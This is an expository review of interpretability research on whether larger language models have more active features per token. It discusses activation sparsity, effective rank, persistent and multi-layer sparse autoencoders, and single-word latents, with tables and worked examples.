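Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured how many neurons a model needs at once. They tested Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The neurons rarely output exactly zero, so the researchers had to decide which values were small enough to ignore. On each token, they kept the fewest values whose absolute sizes added up to a share $p$ of the total, and set the rest to zero. For example, if $p$ is 0.8 and a layer's values are 5, 3, 1 and 1, the rule keeps the 5 and the 3.

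They tried a range of values for $p$ and measured accuracy on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and language understanding. The critical sparsity is the largest share of neurons they could set to zero while the model kept at least 99% of its original accuracy. It tends to rise with model size. For the base Gemma 3 models, it goes from 50% at 1B to 74% at 27B.

A larger model has more neurons, so the share of neurons active on a token can fall while the number of active neurons rises. Suppose a small model activates 5,000 of its 10,000 neurons on a token and a larger one activates 12,000 of its 40,000. The active share falls from 50% to 30%, but the number of active neurons more than doubles.

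The next table shows the number of active neurons per feed-forward layer in the Gemma 3 models, calculated by multiplying the active share by the number of neurons in the layer. The counts are averages over layers, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active share, base | Active number, base | Active share, instruction-tuned | Active number, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
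| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50% | 3,440 | 50% | 3,460 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 41% | 4,240 | 37% | 3,810 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 31% | 4,690 | 21% | 3,260 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 26% | 5,570 | 16% | 3,430 |

The number of active neurons per layer grows by 62% from 1B to 27B in the base models but hardly changes in the instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning doesn't change the 27B model's size, but it reduces the number of active neurons per layer by 38%, enough to cancel the increase from 1B to 27B.

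The number of active neurons also depends on the shape of the network. Qwen2.5-14B, which has narrower feed-forward layers than Qwen2.5-7B, needs about 3,900 active neurons per layer, compared with 7,400 for the smaller model. A count across the whole network also depends on depth. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and Gemma 3 1B has 26, so the total number of active neurons grows 3.9-fold from the 1B to the 27B in the base models and 2.4-fold in the instruction-tuned ones.

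These numbers describe what the models need for nine particular tests. A neuron that helps with rhyme may be useless for multiple-choice science questions, and this method would count it as inactive. The critical sparsity varied considerably between tests, and a limit other than 99% would also change the count.

### Why active neurons are not active features

One feature can activate several neurons, and one neuron can respond to many features. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that responded to the phrase "social security". Each also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the three neurons had little else in common, so the sum of their values separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. The three active neurons therefore represent one feature on that phrase.

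The average number of neurons per feature may also change with model size. Suppose a small model has 20 active features on a token and uses three separate neurons for each, while a larger model has 60 active features and uses one neuron for each. Both have 60 active neurons, but the larger model represents three times as many features. So the number of features can grow even if the neuron count stays flat, as it does for the instruction-tuned Gemma models. A rising neuron count could just as well come from more neurons per feature as from more features.

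Feed-forward neurons also show only what one layer adds to the residual stream. If an early layer adds a feature indicating that the text is in French, that feature can stay in the stream without any neuron in a later layer responding to it.

### Effective rank

Szatkowski and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the activations occupy, without setting any neurons to zero. For a batch of tokens, they calculated the singular values $\sigma_i$, which describe how large the activations are along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and divided each value by the sum of them all to get its share, $q_i$. The effective number of directions, called the effective rank, is $\exp(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i)$. Lieberum and colleagues used the same formula for the effective number of active latents.

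On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the effective rank was consistently a smaller share of the layer's dimensions in larger Gemma and Llama models. The effective rank itself could still have risen. For instance, if it were 40% of the 6,912 dimensions in Gemma 3 1B and 20% of the 21,504 in Gemma 3 27B, it would grow from about 2,800 to 4,300.

The batch size may also explain some of the decline, because the effective rank can't exceed the number of tokens in the batch. With 5,000 tokens, the effective rank could reach at most 72% of the dimensions in the 1B model and 23% in the 27B model.

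Effective rank is a poor measure of how many features are active on each token, because it pools all the tokens in a batch. If a layer represents 1,000 equally common features with perpendicular directions, the effective rank over a large batch is about 1,000 whether each token has one active feature or ten. In superposition, the total number of features can also be far higher than the rank.

### Do features last longer in larger models?

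If features stay active for more tokens in a larger model, more of them could be active at any one time, even if the model has no new ones. A standard SAE processes each token separately, so it has no direct way to represent such persistence. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each latent a state that carries over from one token to the next:

$$h_j(t) = \lambda_j\, h_j(t-1) + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j(t)$$

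Here $a_j(t)$ is the new activation of latent $j$ on token $t$, and $h_j(t)$ is the state the decoder uses to reconstruct the residual stream. The SAE learns a persistence $\lambda_j$ for each latent. At a persistence of 0.5, half of the state remains after one token without new activation, and a quarter after two.

Tests on standard SAEs suggest that some of what the residual stream represents persists across tokens. In Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B, the residual stream stayed closer than usual to a latent's direction for many tokens after that latent was active. This effect faded much faster in text made of sentences from different documents, which implies that much of it comes from the continuing subject of a document.

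Luo and colleagues then trained persistent SAEs on ten models: seven Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and an average of 20 new activations per token during training. Median persistence tended to be higher in larger models. Its rank correlation with parameter count was 0.93 across all ten models and 0.89 within Pythia.

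The correlation is strong, but most latents persist only briefly, even in the largest Pythia model. The last column of the table follows from the persistence and assumes that the latent does not activate again.

| Model | Latent | Persistence | Tokens until less than 1% of the state remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | Median | 0.125 | 3 |
| Pythia-12b | Median | 0.338 | 5 |
| Pythia-160m | 95th percentile | 0.445 | 6 |
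| Pythia-12b | 95th percentile | 0.622 | 10 |

A few latents last much longer. One in Gemma 2 2B that responds to cosmology has a persistence of 0.918, so its state takes 54 tokens to fall below 1% of its initial value. A latent can also stay active by switching on repeatedly while the text stays on the same subject.

The SAE's settings are unlikely to explain the size of the trend. For Pythia-160m, increasing the length of the training texts from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median persistence only from 0.122 to 0.151, and different starting values had little effect.

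Longer-lasting features raise the number active at once only if new ones keep starting at a similar rate. If 20 features switch on at each token and last for two tokens on average, 40 are active at a time. If they last twice as long but half as many switch on, the number stays at 40. A count of latents could even fall if one lasting latent for a topic replaced several that an ordinary SAE used in turn. The experiment can't show which happens as models grow, because every SAE had the same limit of 20 new activations.

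The fixed budget might have caused some of the trend. It limits new activations but not states carried over from earlier tokens, so an SAE can use more than 20 latents on a token by keeping old ones active. If larger models have more active features, training would tend to favor higher persistence in their SAEs, even if no single feature lasted longer. Luo and colleagues suggest instead that larger models devote more features to following long contexts, but they have not tested this explanation.

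Carrying states over also makes it less clear which latents count as active. In Gemma 2 2B, an average token had 23 new activations but 560 non-zero states, most of them small remainders. The 80 largest states explained as much variance as all of them (72.5%), and the 20 largest explained 68.9%. Pythia-160m had 22 new activations and 476 non-zero states, and again the 80 largest explained as much variance as all of them. The L0 on the same token could therefore be about 20, 80 or 500, depending on which states a researcher includes.

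### Do features last through more layers?

Features can also persist from one layer to the next. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on residual stream activations from all layers of a model, treating each layer's activation as a separate example, so the same latent can be active at several layers. Because every layer adds to the same stream, they expected latents to stay active in later layers once they switched on.

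To test this, they measured how widely each latent's activity spreads across the layers. Over 10 million tokens, the variance in layer for a single latent was on average 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents combined, depending on the model. This percentage would be 0% if every latent were active at only one layer. It broadly increased with model size.

On a single token, however, most latents were active at only one layer. For a given latent, the variance in active layer on one token was only about 1% to 10% of the variance over all tokens. A latent might be active at layer 4 on one token and at layer 9 on another, without being active at the layers between. The trend with model size therefore shows mainly that latents in larger models are active at a wider range of layers across tokens, and is weak evidence that they stay active through more layers on a given token.

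Lawson and colleagues also found that activations at neighbouring layers are more similar in larger models. If this is because features stay in the stream for longer, more features would be present at each layer. However, the number of different latents active across the whole network could fall. With 32 active latents at each of 24 layers, each token has 768 latent activations, which involve 768 different latents if each is active at one layer but only 192 if each is active at four.

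The number of active latents was 32 at every layer of every model, so an effect of model size could appear only in the reconstruction errors. The table gives these errors averaged over all layers, for dictionaries with 64 latents per dimension of the residual stream.

| Model | FVU | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 9.7% | 0.57 |
| Pythia-160m | 10.6% | 0.43 |
| Pythia-410m | 8.1% | 0.41 |
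| Pythia-1b | 9.5% | 0.40 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 10.6% | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.0% | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 0.35 |

Within Pythia, neither measure rises steadily over a 20-fold increase in parameters. This is modest evidence against a large increase in active features up to 1.4 billion parameters. The evidence isn't stronger because the dictionaries grew with the models' width, and a larger dictionary can compensate for having too few active latents. Gao and colleagues found higher errors for larger models when the dictionary size stayed the same. Massive activations, which Delisle and Tan found in Pythia-1.4b, could also make that model's FVU look too low.

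The FVU is two to three times higher for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. These models differ from Pythia in design and training as well as size. Which of them is harder to reconstruct depends on which of the two error measures is used.

### Latents for single words

A larger model might also represent different kinds of features, with fewer for individual words and more for meanings in context. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, counted latents that respond mainly to one word and its variants, such as "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular". A latent qualified if at least 60% of its 20 strongest activations were on the same complete word and its second-strongest activation was at least 30% below its strongest (for example, 6 and 10).

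By this rule, the share of single-word latents was 1.48% in GPT-2 small, 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. Cho and colleagues present this trend only as a description, because three models are too few to establish its form, and they consider the two Gemma models the fairest comparison.

The figure for GPT-2 may not be comparable with the others. It is the 364 latents from all 12 layers divided by the 24,576 latents in a single layer. Dividing by the latents in all 12 layers gives 0.12%, which is lower than either Gemma figure. The Gemma figures can't both have been calculated the way the GPT-2 figure was, because the share in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B alone (0.50%) is higher than that model's overall share. If they are averages per layer, the decline from GPT-2 to Gemma disappears.

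The dictionaries also differ in size relative to the model. GPT-2's has 32 latents per model dimension, while the Gemma dictionaries have 7.1 for the 2B and 4.6 for the 9B. In tests on GPT-2, Cho and colleagues found that making the dictionary eight times larger raised the share of single-word latents from 0.8% to 1.48%. How the SAE was made had an even larger effect. Single-word latents were 46 times as common in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B as in a different collection for Llama 3.1 8B.

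A second method of detection shows no clear decline from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. It identifies latents whose dictionary direction is much closer to one word's starting vector than to any other's. It found 51 to 157 such latents per layer in the 2B model and 42 to 157 in the 9B. But the method includes only the 1% of latents in each layer with the largest gap in closeness, about 164 out of 16,384, so it could hide a real difference.

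Even if larger models had fewer single-word latents, the effect on L0 would be tiny. The examples that Cho and colleagues list for GPT-2 are each active on 0.009% to 0.024% of tokens. If all 364 were each active on 0.02% of tokens, together they would add 0.07 active latents per token.
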